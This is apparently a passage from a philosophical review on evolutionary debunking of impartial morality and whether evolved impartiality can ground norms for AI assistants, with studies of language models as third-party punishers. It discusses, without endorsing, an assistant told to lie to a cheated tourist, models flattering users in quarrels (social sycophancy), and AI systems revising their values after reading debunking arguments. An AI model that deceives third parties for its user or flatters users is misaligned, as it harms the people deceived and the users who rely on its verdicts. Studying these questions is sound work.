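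Hooker also notes that beliefs can spread for reasons unrelated to truth or evolution. Universal benevolence, for example, may have become popular through the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that selection's inability to explain a principle does not make the principle true. They claim only that when two widely shared intuitions conflict, and we can trace just one to a process unconnected with truth, we should prefer the other. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing a good deal about where both intuitions came from.

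### If loyalty goes, so does the badness of pain

Universal benevolence requires giving everyone's good equal weight, but it does not specify what anyone's good is. Kahane thinks this defeats the argument. If selection explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. So if the argument undermines the man's loyalty to his brother, it also undermines his belief that suffering is bad. That leaves a principle of equal concern with no definite account of what is good for anyone. Some stranger ideals might survive, such as a life of ascetic contemplation, but few utilitarians would want to maximise them.

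Kahane considers several replies open to de Lazari-Radek and Singer and argues that each also protects partiality. They could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people say the same about their special duties to their children. They could let us start from convictions that seem overwhelmingly plausible, but loyal friends could then start from theirs. They could also give up realism, which would preserve the claim that pain is bad but make strict impartiality very hard to defend, because most people's attitudes conflict with it. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly calls the strategy "unstable in both directions". Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, had already argued that philosophers cannot use such arguments against a few moral views they dislike without endangering the rest.

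Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by reversing the usual evolutionary explanation of why we hate pain. He suggests that animals may have hated pain from the beginning, because pain really is bad and even simple creatures can tell. Selection would then have favoured animals that felt pain when injured, since they took more care to avoid injury. If so, our belief that pain is bad is a response to the fact that it is bad.

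But pain and the hatred of it could also have evolved together as a general-purpose alarm that needs few resources. Bramble admits that he cannot fully answer this objection, and relies on how pain feels. He argues that pain seems to deserve our hatred, and that an arbitrary alarm signal would not need to seem that way. This is weak evidence, because creatures that evolved to hate pain would probably feel that way about it too. If a feeling can reveal value so directly, a mother might also say that her love for her child reveals a special duty.

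Kahane's dilemma therefore seems to defeat the evolutionary argument against partiality. Equal consideration may still be correct, but its defenders need another argument for it.

### A short step from justifying oneself

Selection may also explain more of equal consideration than de Lazari-Radek and Singer allow. In 1981, Singer himself suggested how people could have reached it. Someone who has to justify his conduct to a whole community needs a reason that doesn't depend on his own interest, because nobody else has any reason to accept "it suited me" as a justification. Singer thought people could extend this disinterestedness until they gave equal weight to everybody's interests.

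Several theories of third-party judgement explain why people would justify themselves in this way. An accuser needs bystanders to join her, and someone who condemns an act in general terms shows potential partners how she will behave. If such habits lead easily to equal consideration, natural selection may explain it indirectly. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* sketches how a debunker could make this argument about inclusive values in general. It quotes Darwin, who thought that once people sympathised with all the members of their own nation, "only an artificial barrier" would keep their sympathy from extending to the rest of humanity.

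Singer can reply that people took this step by reasoning, so evolution no more discredits it than it discredits arithmetic. But a conclusion reached by sound reasoning is no better justified than its premises. If people started from an evolved need to satisfy their neighbours, Street can raise the same doubts about the conclusion as about the need. If equal consideration is self-evident and needs no premises, it is odd that so few people noticed. *Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) quotes the historian Siep Stuurman, who says that for most of history people found the stranger's inferiority self-evident.

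At best, the theories of origin explain why people apply their group's rules evenly, not why the interests of people outside the group should count. The stallholder could satisfy the whole village by citing a rule that only villagers must get the right change, because nobody there has to answer to the tourist. Singer calls it arbitrary to stop at the edge of a group, but Tomasello's hunters could answer that membership makes someone deserving. To refute them, Singer needs an argument that membership is morally irrelevant, which he cannot get from the evolution of public justification alone.

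### Ethics as a social technology

Some philosophers ask what moral norms do for people rather than whether they match an independent truth. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a social technology. He argues that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups but not enough to live peacefully, so they worked out shared rules to deal with the resulting conflicts. In his view, people make moral progress when they find rules that handle these conflicts better. Street's argument has little force against this view, because Kitcher does not claim that people discovered moral truths that already existed.

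But how well a tool works depends on whose problems it is meant to solve. A village that cheats tourists may still be peaceful, and its rules would then do their original job well. Kitcher needs some basis for saying that the villagers are mistaken.

Kitcher and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson look for it in the methods by which people reach moral conclusions. Blunden and Lane compare this to medicine, where doctors trust a drug more after a double-blind trial because the trial guards against wishful thinking. Debates about slavery had no such safeguard. Powerful people could exclude anyone whose views were inconvenient, and they mistook their own opinions for what was natural. Anderson and Kitcher recommend giving equal weight to the views of everyone affected and conducting "experiments in living", in which people try new arrangements and see how everyone fares.

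This method appears to show that abolition was progress without first assuming that slavery was wrong. Blunden and Lane object that it assumes something almost as strong, that everyone affected has equal standing, because otherwise there is little reason to give them all an equal say. Darwall found a similar circularity in Tomasello's history, where hunters must already have authority over each other in order to create it.

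The objection is stronger for values than for facts. A slaveholder who wanted to know how enslaved people lived would have learned more by asking them than by asking other slaveholders, whatever he thought of their moral standing. Better methods of inquiry can therefore expose convenient falsehoods, such as the claim that the enslaved were content. But if a slaveholder accepted all the facts and still did not care, an impartial investigation could not show that he was mistaken without assuming that the enslaved were his moral equals.

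### What strangers need from one another

Blunden and Lane try to fill the gap by asking how people benefit from believing in equality. They define moral universalism as the view that all humans have equal moral standing simply for being human, regardless of their relationship to us. This is weaker than complete impartiality, since it allows special duties to family and friends. They argue that universalist norms help people cooperate in large, anonymous groups.

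Large groups do not always need such norms. Clans and tribes can organise many people through obligations to kin, often while encouraging them to distrust everyone else. Following Joseph Henrich, Blunden and Lane think that medieval Western Europe was different because the Church had weakened its clans. From the fifth century, the Church restricted marriages between cousins and between in-laws, and people increasingly lived among, married and traded with non-relatives. Someone who seemed to treat strangers fairly on principle was then a more attractive partner than someone who did so only when it benefited them.

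Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between countries. Universalist attitudes are weaker where kinship ties are tighter. Countries whose people show less favouritism towards relatives and compatriots tend to have better institutions, which predict higher productivity. Countries with looser kinship ties are also richer, even after researchers account for geography, Christianity and European ancestry. These findings fit the theory, but prosperity may itself loosen kinship ties, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of believing that strangers are one's equals.

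If the theory is right, it gives the tourist some protection. Where most customers are strangers, a norm that protects anyone who comes to the stall makes people more willing to trade. Blunden and Lane add that the norm works best when people value it for its own sake. If the stallholder explained that he was honest with strangers because it was good for business, they might wonder what he would do when it wasn't. Blunden and Lane call this a *self-effacing* function, because people lose the benefit if they follow the norm only to get it.

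Blunden and Lane use the same point to explain why universal norms extend to people who will never be useful. Someone who claims to respect all human beings but respects only potential partners looks like a hypocrite, and the easiest way to avoid this is to believe sincerely in equality. However, people can protect their reputations with excuses. Blunden and Lane describe how Europeans who professed equality justified unequal treatment by appealing to economic productivity, natural differences between the sexes, supposed racial hierarchies and the idea that some peoples were less advanced. A trader could also be consistent about a narrower principle, such as honesty towards all customers. The function of universal norms therefore gives the least support to people who have nothing to offer, such as the very poor in distant countries. Blunden and Lane's definition also leaves out animals, which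 Singer's circle includes.

Blunden and Lane address people who already believe in universalism and depend on strangers for much of what they need, but have begun to doubt. They hope to restore these people's confidence by showing that the belief serves a purpose, but they do not claim to have shown that it is true. A debunker could accept the whole history and conclude instead that people believe in human equality because the belief was good for trade. Both could be right, since a belief can be worth keeping without being true in the realist's sense.

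### What each side would have to show

Street and Joyce would have to show that selection explains the content of impartial judgements as well as people's ability to make them. Evidence that selection favoured people who condemned cheats would not show that it influenced the belief that strangers count as much as brothers. Their most promising explanation of that belief is that people reached it from the practice of public justification, but they would also have to rule out that people took that step because it was sound.

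De Lazari-Radek and Singer need an argument for equal consideration that does not start from evolved attitudes. They also need a reason to trust our belief about pain that would not equally support a devoted parent's belief in favouring their own child. It would help them if people in unconnected societies had reasoned their way to the same principle. The Stoics held that all human beings can recognise the good, but they also divided humanity into a wise minority and a majority of fools, and their ideas served to justify imperial hierarchies.

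Kahane's dilemma doesn't show that the man may excuse his brother either. It defends family loyalty against one kind of objection, but gives no reason to think that loyalty outweighs the tourist's claim. A defender of loyalty would still have to explain why the duty to look after a brother extends to helping him keep a stranger's money, which is much harder than explaining why a man should feed his own children first.

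Anderson and Kitcher need a reason to consult excluded people that would persuade someone who does not already regard those people as equals. Blunden and Lane have to show that universal norms support cooperation better than the nearest substitute, perhaps fair dealing with fellow citizens and paying customers. Otherwise, their argument would support protecting the tourist only while she is a customer.

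## Can evolved impartiality ground norms for artificial agents?

Suppose the stallholder has an AI assistant that does his accounts and answers customers' messages. While adding up the day's takings, it finds that he took a twenty from the tourist and gave her change for a ten. It also finds a message to his brother boasting about it. That evening the tourist writes to ask whether there has been a mistake, and he tells the assistant to reply that she paid with a ten. The assistant could send the lie, refuse, urge him to pay her back, or tell her what happened.

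An artificial agent is in much the same position as a human bystander, except that it has no relatives to protect and no reason to fear revenge. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that machines could therefore judge more impartially than people do. But even if a machine could judge impartially, we would still have to ask which norms follow from impartiality and whether they bind the machine. For example, favouring neither the buyer nor the seller doesn't determine what a fair price is.

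### A judge without a brother

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) list six features of this observer. It knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, has no special interest in anyone, is free of passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise like a normal person. It resembles Adam Smith's impartial spectator but is less emotional. No human comes close to this ideal, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could help people come closer.

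Their proposed advisor would gather facts, compare the available options with the user's own moral principles, and recommend the option that fits best. Most people don't have a moral theory, so it would ask them what they think about various situations and work out their principles from the answers. Sometimes its advice would be unwelcome. A user who claims to be an impartial utilitarian might learn that he ought to give away half his income. He could then decide to give a third, or conclude that he is not a utilitarian after all. (*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* takes up the idea with a design that combines several language models.)

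Unlike Firth's observer, this advisor can't consider every fact, so somebody has to decide which facts matter. Giubilini and Savulescu leave this to the user. All its advice therefore takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", and it favours nobody unless the user tells it to. It could presumably help a stallholder who cares only about his family's income to word his lie well.

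Giubilini and Savulescu want to prevent this with "moral filters", chosen with the help of a panel of experts, which might, for example, stop the advisor from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that this would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is justified, such as to save somebody from starvation. In the tourist's case, the advisor would refuse to help the stallholder only because experts had already ruled out theft, not because an impartial observer had considered the dispute. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that liberal societies enforce such rules on everyone without first settling whether morality is objective. This is a reasonable defence of the filter, but it bases the norm on existing institutions rather than on impartial observation.

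Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, stays closer to Smith. A person's inner spectator is limited to what that person knows and tends to reflect the prejudices of the society that formed it. Tomczak suggests that people could also consult an external spectator, a program trained on a much wider range of circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime. The stallholder might learn from it how his trick looks to people who travel. But a program trained only on his own society could amplify that society's mistakes, because people would follow its advice and reinforce the attitudes it had learned. Tomczak also concedes that when the inner and external spectators disagree, we may have no way to tell which is better justified.

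The most ambitious claims appear in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where several researchers set out their views. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that humans evolved to favour themselves and their groups, which often makes them behave badly, and that engineers could build machines without this bias. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thinks such a machine could have what Kant called a holy will, which is never tempted to do wrong. Much of the evidence about human bystanders makes this attractive, because people punish friends more leniently than strangers and worry about retaliation, and a machine need not do either.

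However, removing a bias does not supply a standard. A machine could apply the rule "stallholders may cheat tourists" equally to brothers and enemies. The Andersons therefore want machines to learn principles from cases in which ethicists agree about the right answer. This is sensible, but evolved favouritism may influence the ethicists too.

Customer choice may also lead machines to favour their users. Companies keep developing the products that customers choose, and many customers would probably prefer an assistant that takes their side. The stallholder might well replace an assistant that exposed him. Customers would then be selecting for loyalty, much as partner choice made a loyal ally more valuable than an even-handed one. A machine's impartiality may also be easy to remove. Alan Winfield, another contributor to the 2019 paper, reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot aggressive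 by changing less than one line of code.

### Learning fairness in company

If engineers can't leave favouritism out, machines may have to learn impartiality much as children do. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks how a machine could come to reliably notice the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. He compares this to learning a language. Software can learn much of a language's structure from many examples, without anyone programming in the grammar. He suggests that it might similarly learn from human interaction what counts as harm, a promise or a betrayal.

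On this account, an impartial standpoint begins as an aid to prediction. A foraging animal needs to know where food and water are relative to each other, as well as to itself. Infants likewise have to learn how other people treat one another. Railton cites evidence that children prefer to learn from people who have proved reliable with others, whether or not the children feel close to them. A machine could build the same kind of map of how people treat one another without having feelings.

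But a swindler also needs an accurate social map. The better the assistant understands what the tourist remembers and how readily she trusts people, the more convincing its lie could be. Railton therefore adds that the machine must give other people's goals some weight for their own sake. He argues that this would be essential, because the most capable communities are those whose members share information and keep their commitments. Self-driving cars, for instance, would become safer if they all pooled their data instead of using it to compete. He also notes that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention and long-term planning, which suggests that ethical insensitivity often comes with wider deficits.

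This supports cooperation within a community of learners better than it supports fairness to outsiders. Stallholders could share everything they know about tourists and so cheat them more efficiently. What the machine learns also depends on whom it observes. If nobody in the market objects when a visitor is given the wrong change, the assistant may learn that this is acceptable. Railton partly answers the problem by pointing to three- and four-year-olds, who question an authority's rules when they think those rules are harmful or unfair. He thinks highly capable machines would be more dangerous if they couldn't question their instructions. An assistant that can question them could at least refuse to write the stallholder's reply.

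In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) proposes letting artificial agents evolve. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must have intentions, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Artificial agents normally fail to be moral agents because they don't both respond to moral reasons and act autonomously. For example, an assistant that refuses to lie only because its makers forbade it is following their decision rather than making its own, while one that set its own goals might not care about honesty. If a machine evolved to respond to moral reasons, nobody would have dictated that it do so.

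If artificial agents evolved by selection, their norms would depend on what they had to do to survive. If users decided which assistants to copy, we would expect the assistants to be loyal to their users. If assistants chose each other as partners, they might become fair to each other but ignore strangers. Designers could reward fairness to strangers directly, but then they would have chosen the norm themselves. Sharon Street asks why selection should have led humans to the moral truth, and a sceptic could ask the same about these agents.

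Gudmunsen's better argument is that artificial agents would offer a non-human perspective, which could make human moral theories more objective. If machines with a very different history also concluded that strangers count equally, that would be some evidence that the conclusion doesn't merely reflect our past. The evidence would be much weaker if the machines had learned from human writing, because their history would then depend on ours.

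Michael Tomasello has also begun to apply his work on evolution to machines. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he recommends that researchers who want more human-like AI study how biological agents evolved. He thinks of an agent as a feedback system that pursues a goal, decides how to reach it and checks its progress. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he describes four types of agent that appeared one after another among our ancestors: goal-directed early vertebrates, intentional early mammals, rational early apes, and early humans, who began to act together. Language then helped humans, who could already pursue goals together, to coordinate.

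A language model starts with language, without ever having needed a partner or belonged to a group. On Tomasello's theory, when it writes "we don't do that here", the sentence would therefore lack much of the force it has when a person says it. Engineers could try to supply the missing stages, but humans also learned to distinguish "us" from outsiders through that same history. An assistant that thought of itself and the stallholder as "we" might be less inclined to help the tourist.

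### Who answers to the tourist?

Suppose the assistant impartially concludes that the stallholder owes her ten. She then has what Stephen Darwall calls second-personal authority to demand it from him and hold him to account if he refuses. It is much less clear what she could demand from the assistant if it lied to her. It could apologise, but it has no money of its own to repay her with and no friends it could lose over the lie.

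Several accounts of human morality rely on people having something to lose. Sandy, for example, risked looking like a hypocrite when she condemned Danny. An assistant that condemns theft takes no comparable risk, but its maker does. If millions of copies behave alike, one lie is evidence about all of them, so a company whose assistant lies to strangers could lose a great deal of trust.

Tomczak argues that people can't escape responsibility by programming a machine to act on its own, because humans have ethical commitments to one another and machines do not. The Andersons, in Poulsen and colleagues, agree that machines lack the qualities that make humans responsible. They welcome this because they want the blame for a machine's misconduct to fall on the people who designed and built it.

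Another difficulty with Rosas's holy will is that moral norms would not bind it. Kant thought that "ought" did not apply to such a will, because it would do right anyway. If engineers built one, moral norms would only describe how it behaves. Philip Pettit similarly objected that Tomasello's hunters could have shared their meat fairly without any idea that they ought to.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks we should not try to make machines moral subjects, meaning beings that owe duties or are owed them. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she assumes that ethics is the behaviour that maintains a society. People make both their machines and their ethical systems, so they have to decide what place machines should have rather than discover it. Bryson accepts that a society could treat machines as responsible agents but thinks it would be unwise, partly because owners and manufacturers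 could then shift their obligations onto the machines.

Others deny that machines could be moral agents because they have no experiences. But the philosopher Jen Semler argues in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* that the abilities a moral agent needs, such as acting and responding to moral reasons, do not require consciousness. If she is right, we can't rule out the assistant as a moral agent just because it feels nothing when it reads the tourist's message. Her argument doesn't answer Bryson, though, who mainly asks whether we should create such agents, not whether we could.

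Railton's comparison with corporations may be more useful. Companies and governments have no single consciousness or feelings, yet they make contracts, and people hold them to their obligations. He thinks we might develop similar relations with machines, and even negotiate terms with those that can make commitments and regulate their own behaviour. But a fine on a company makes its owners poorer, which gives people with power over it a reason to change its conduct. Penalising the assistant would achieve little unless the penalty also affected its maker or the stallholder.

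Impartiality can be worth something without accountability. A smoke alarm can be right about a fire even though nobody can blame it for a false alarm, and the assistant can be right that the stallholder owes ten. But somebody has to answer for what happens next. For now, the stallholder is the obvious person to answer for the theft, and he and the maker are the obvious people to answer for any lie the assistant sends. The norm "do not lie to customers" can govern what the assistant does by binding the people who build and use it, whether or not the norm also binds the assistant.

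### Choosing the rule before knowing one's place

If people have to answer for the norms, they also need a fair way of choosing them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will have in it. The macaques that chose between trays of grapes faced a very simple version of this choice. Under this approach, the machine needs no special moral insight because it only has to follow the principles people choose.

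Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. Some members' fields had more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the members with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the richest. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. The other three members were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study were told this beforehand.

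After the harvest, participants received a new position at random and said which principle they would choose now. The last two columns of the table compare those who chose behind the veil with those who had known their position. For example, if half of those who had known their position chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of those who chose behind the veil did.

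| Study | What changed | Participants | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off | Odds of keeping one's choice against self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 239 | 9.3 times | 8.6 times |
| 2 | Larger repeat of the first | 890 | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 | Participants harvested in a live game | 891 | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 times | No clear difference |
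| 5 | The principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The first study's estimates are very uncertain, so the larger studies are a better guide to the effect. Among people in the second study who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept to that principle when it would no longer benefit them, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil did not simply make people more consistent.

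Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first study, mentioning fairness predicted participants' choices much better than their attitude to risk did. But participants gave their reasons only after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they made out of caution. The fourth study also raises a doubt, because participants still preferred to help the worst-off when they knew the worst-off were programs, and people could hardly owe fairness to programs. The fifth study suggests that the veil may have little effect unless someone describes the principles in words.

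The result is harder to apply to the tourist than it looks. If she is richer than the stallholder, an assistant told to help the worst-off might let him keep her money. Smith's spectator forbids a poor man to steal from a rich one, and most people would agree. A principle for sharing out help does not settle who owns the money. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls put equal basic liberties first, and meant his principles for the main institutions of society rather than for every situation. Philosophers disagree about whether those institutions include private companies, so it is even less clear that the principles apply to a company's assistant.

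It makes more sense to use the veil to choose a rule for assistants in general. People who don't know whether they will be the stallholder or the tourist would want an assistant they could trust with their accounts, but they would not want other people's assistants to deceive them. They might choose a rule such as "keep your user's secrets, but never lie for him". An assistant that followed this rule would refuse to send the reply and urge the stallholder to return the money, but it would not report him over a ten. They might well choose a different rule for serious crimes.

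This would make the assistant partial to its user within limits, much as a lawyer is partial to a client but may not lie to the court. The rule would still be impartial in how people choose it and in applying to every assistant. Evolution helps explain why people find this natural, since Tomasello's hunters also held anyone who took a role to the same standard. But the veil protects the tourist only if the people behind it know they might turn out to be visitors. If only villagers choose, and each knows he will be a villager, they can still agree to cheat her, so the decision to include her must come from something other than the veil.

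### Whose agreement, and for how long?

Most of these proposals rely at some point on what people already agree about. The Andersons would let a machine act on its own only in areas where ethicists agree. Rosas thinks we needn't wait for absolute moral truths, because few of us would dismiss human rights and democratic law as fictions. Both have a point, since we can know that the stallholder should return the ten without solving the deepest problems of moral philosophy.

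But communities have agreed on terrible things, including slavery, and a machine that learned its principles from slaveholders would have learned to return people who escaped. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that artificial advisors assume stable, universal principles, although people's values change with their experience and society. If people build their current agreement into machines that advise millions, they may find it harder to notice its errors later.

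The models of punishment suggest that the danger is greater than it first appears. Unlike the punishers at the irrigation ditch, an assistant loses nothing when it refuses a request or reports an offence. Machines could therefore largely solve the second-order free-rider problem, but punishment can maintain almost any rule, useful or not. If a town's custom was to cheat visitors and shun anyone who warned them, assistants at every stall could enforce it without tiring or feeling pity, making it much harder for people to break the rule quietly, as some might have done before.

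The Andersons can partly reply that their method forces people to examine inconsistencies in their judgements. Villagers who are outraged at being shortchanged abroad would have to explain why tourists should put up with it in the village. But the villagers could also become consistent by accepting that everyone may cheat foreigners. Human laws also record a society's agreement, and people have often reformed them. So encoding a consensus need not make it permanent, provided that people can still challenge and change what the machine does, including people whom the original consensus left out.

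Some scholars prefer advisors that only encourage users to reflect and leave the judgement to them, which avoids imposing one answer on everybody. But if the stallholder reflects for an hour and still wants to send the lie, the assistant has to either help him or refuse. An assistant that leaves every decision to its user will help, and so favour him over the person he is lying to.

### When the machine reads the debunkers

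An assistant might abandon even carefully chosen norms. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that a capable machine will probably encounter arguments that evolution discredits human values, and may change its own values in response. They discuss this as part of the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that AI systems act on appropriate values.

Developers could aim to align a machine with what people want, the result of a procedure such as a vote, a stated moral principle, or whatever the true moral theory requires. Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments affect all four aims. People may want different things once they hear the arguments. A fair procedure might have to exclude preferences that rest on discredited beliefs about outsiders, such as the villagers' view that tourists don't matter. And if evolution has corrupted our values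 beyond repair, we can't trust even our judgement that the machine should follow the true theory. Dale and Saad do not claim that the arguments succeed, but a machine could find a bad argument convincing and act on it.

Hiding the arguments would probably not work. A capable machine could reconstruct them from other things it knows, and might conclude that they were hidden because they were important. Training it to accept every such argument would be reckless, and while training it to accept only the good ones is more promising, the machine might draw the wrong lesson. For example, a machine that learned to distrust favouritism towards our own species might go on to reject the value of family and friendship. If it also followed Guy Kahane's reasoning about pain, it might see nothing bad in the tourist's loss.

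A machine could also apply the argument to its own values, since it got them from humans, whose values evolved and who often influence others by means that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad think it is safer for machines to change their values too little than too much. A foolish response to the arguments could make a safe machine dangerous, and even a sensible one wouldn't fix a machine that was already dangerous.

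Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Only the parliament as a whole could act, and only if its members largely or entirely agreed. An argument that persuaded one member would probably not persuade them all, so mistakes should mostly lead to inaction, which people could correct by replacing members. They want the system to stay responsive to good arguments and open to correction, change its values cautiously, and be affordable enough for developers to use.

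Dale and Saad illustrate a possible test by imagining three copies of a model such as GPT-4, each trained to hold a different view. The copies would receive invented evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The group would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing. This makes the test very easy to pass, and three copies of one model may share mistakes that different instructions don't remove. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the models' design and training data, which should help.

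They acknowledge that the proposal works only where waiting is safer than acting, which isn't true on a motorway. It isn't quite true in the market either. If the stallholder's assistant were a parliament of this kind that needed unanimous agreement, the deontologist would probably block the lie. Another member might block telling the tourist the truth, perhaps because it would betray the user's confidence. The tourist would then get neither an answer nor her money, and the stallholder could still write the lie himself.

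## How language models judge and punish third parties

Dale and Saad propose a test in which several copies of a model vote on a fictional killing. Other researchers have already tested language models as bystanders, mostly in experiments first run on people, and have also asked them to judge real quarrels. The answers vary considerably with the model and the instructions, so each result applies only to the model versions and instructions tested.

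### Fines at almost any price

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, October 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four language models in a version of Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party game. One player divided 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. A bystander with 10 points could wipe out everything the first player had kept, at a price that varied from 0 to 9 points. Each bystander made 60 decisions, one for every combination of division and price. Liu and colleagues ran each model 1,017 times, giving it the age, gender and personality scores of a different human participant each time.

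All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. In a round where a person had a 50% chance of punishing, o3-mini would have a 92% chance, GPT-3.5 a 97% chance, and DeepSeek-R1 a 98% chance.

People punished more as the division became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models began punishing once the first player kept 16 points instead of 15, and greater unfairness then made little difference. The price also affected them less. In the table's first column, zero would mean that the price had no effect, and GPT-3.5's negative figure means that it punished more when punishment was more expensive.

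| | How strongly a higher price discouraged punishment | Correlation between negative feelings and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

The highest price for punishing was worth only 0.09 yuan to the human participants. A model has nothing to spend its points on, so it isn't clear that it gave up anything of value by punishing.

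For the second column, bystanders rated how good or bad they felt after seeing each division, on a scale from −100 to 100. In three of the four models, these ratings predicted punishment better than they did in people. When Liu and colleagues left the ratings out, both people and models punished less. As a check, 66 other people plotted the answers to sums on the same grid instead of their feelings, and this did not make them more punitive.

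This is good evidence that asking people about their feelings makes them punish more. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the models' decisions may arise from something like an emotional state, and that the experiment rules out a pattern copied from human writing. The second claim seems too strong, because furious people in human writing often retaliate. Once a model has produced a rating of −80, punishment is a likely continuation whether or not anything in the model resembles anger.

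The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like people than the other two. Liu and colleagues compare this to children growing up, but four models from two companies are too few to establish a trend. All four also predate June 2025.

### Punishing when nobody will know

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate Jordan and colleagues' experiment on punishment as a signal of trustworthiness. Each Signaller could pay $2 to take $6 from someone who had shared nothing. The basic agents punished every time. They differed only when the researchers gave each one a persona with its own background and personality and asked it to weigh fairness against profit.

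Even then, Choosers did not trust punishers more than anyone else. The researchers therefore also asked each agent what kind of person its partner was and how that partner might respond. The table shows the average share of the available money that Choosers sent and Signallers returned.

| | People | GPT-4o with personas | GPT-4o with personas and the added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 48% | 50% |
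| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 59% | 55% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 49% | 45% |

With both additions, the agents differed in the same direction as people. Cross and colleagues then varied whether the Chooser would learn what the Signaller had done. In public, 65% of Signallers punished, compared with 49% in private. They attribute the difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to a sincere wish to enforce fairness. They offer both as predictions about people.

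The predictions are worth testing, but the simulation is weak evidence for them. The researchers added instructions until the agents behaved like people, then counted that as validation. The agents that punished may have returned more money simply because the same persona shaped both decisions. In the original experiment, only 41% of people punished in public when punishment was their only signal. GPT-4o punished more often than that even in private, where it supposedly had less reason to.

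### Siding with whoever tells the story

A stallholder might ask a chatbot whether he was wrong to short-change a rude tourist, and the tourist might ask it whether she was wrong to shout at him for cheating her. If the chatbot tells both of them that they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever asks.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for *social sycophancy*, a model's tendency to protect a user's self-image when criticism would be justified. They used ELEPHANT, a test built by Cheng and colleagues that draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. Klem and Peters took 1,000 quarrels in which forum users had cleared the narrator, and paired each with a version told by the other party.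 The models had to say in one word whether the narrator was at fault.

DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82% of the quarrels when Klem and Peters used the programming interface for developers, and in 43% when they used the public website. ChatGPT cleared both narrators more often on its website, by 24 percentage points. Companies often add their own instructions to the public versions, but the study could not identify which feature caused the differences. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect the value placed on social harmony in China. Culture can't be the whole explanation, because the same Chinese company provides both versions.

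Clearing both narrators can also be consistent. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went drinking at a sports bar without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. A fair-minded person who heard only one version, and believed it, might clear whichever narrator told it.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) handles this problem better because it compares two judgements of the same act. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed the act independently and also replied to the user. In their replies, they tended to agree with the user more than in their independent assessments, or to avoid taking a position. A one-sided story can't explain that difference. People also soften their verdicts face to face, although judges are expected not to do so.

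*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that models can start taking users' side before they are trained on which answers people prefer. One would expect that training to be the main cause if customers choose assistants that side with them. The paper tracks a small model, SmolLM3, through its training, using forum posts whose posters had been judged by the forum to be at fault. Before training on sample conversations, the model validated the poster in 5% of its usable answers. Afterwards it did so in 62%, and this fell to 52% after later training on preferences. About a quarter of the answers from before the sample conversations were unusable, too few to account for the rise. The model may have learned from the samples that a helpful assistant is a supportive one.

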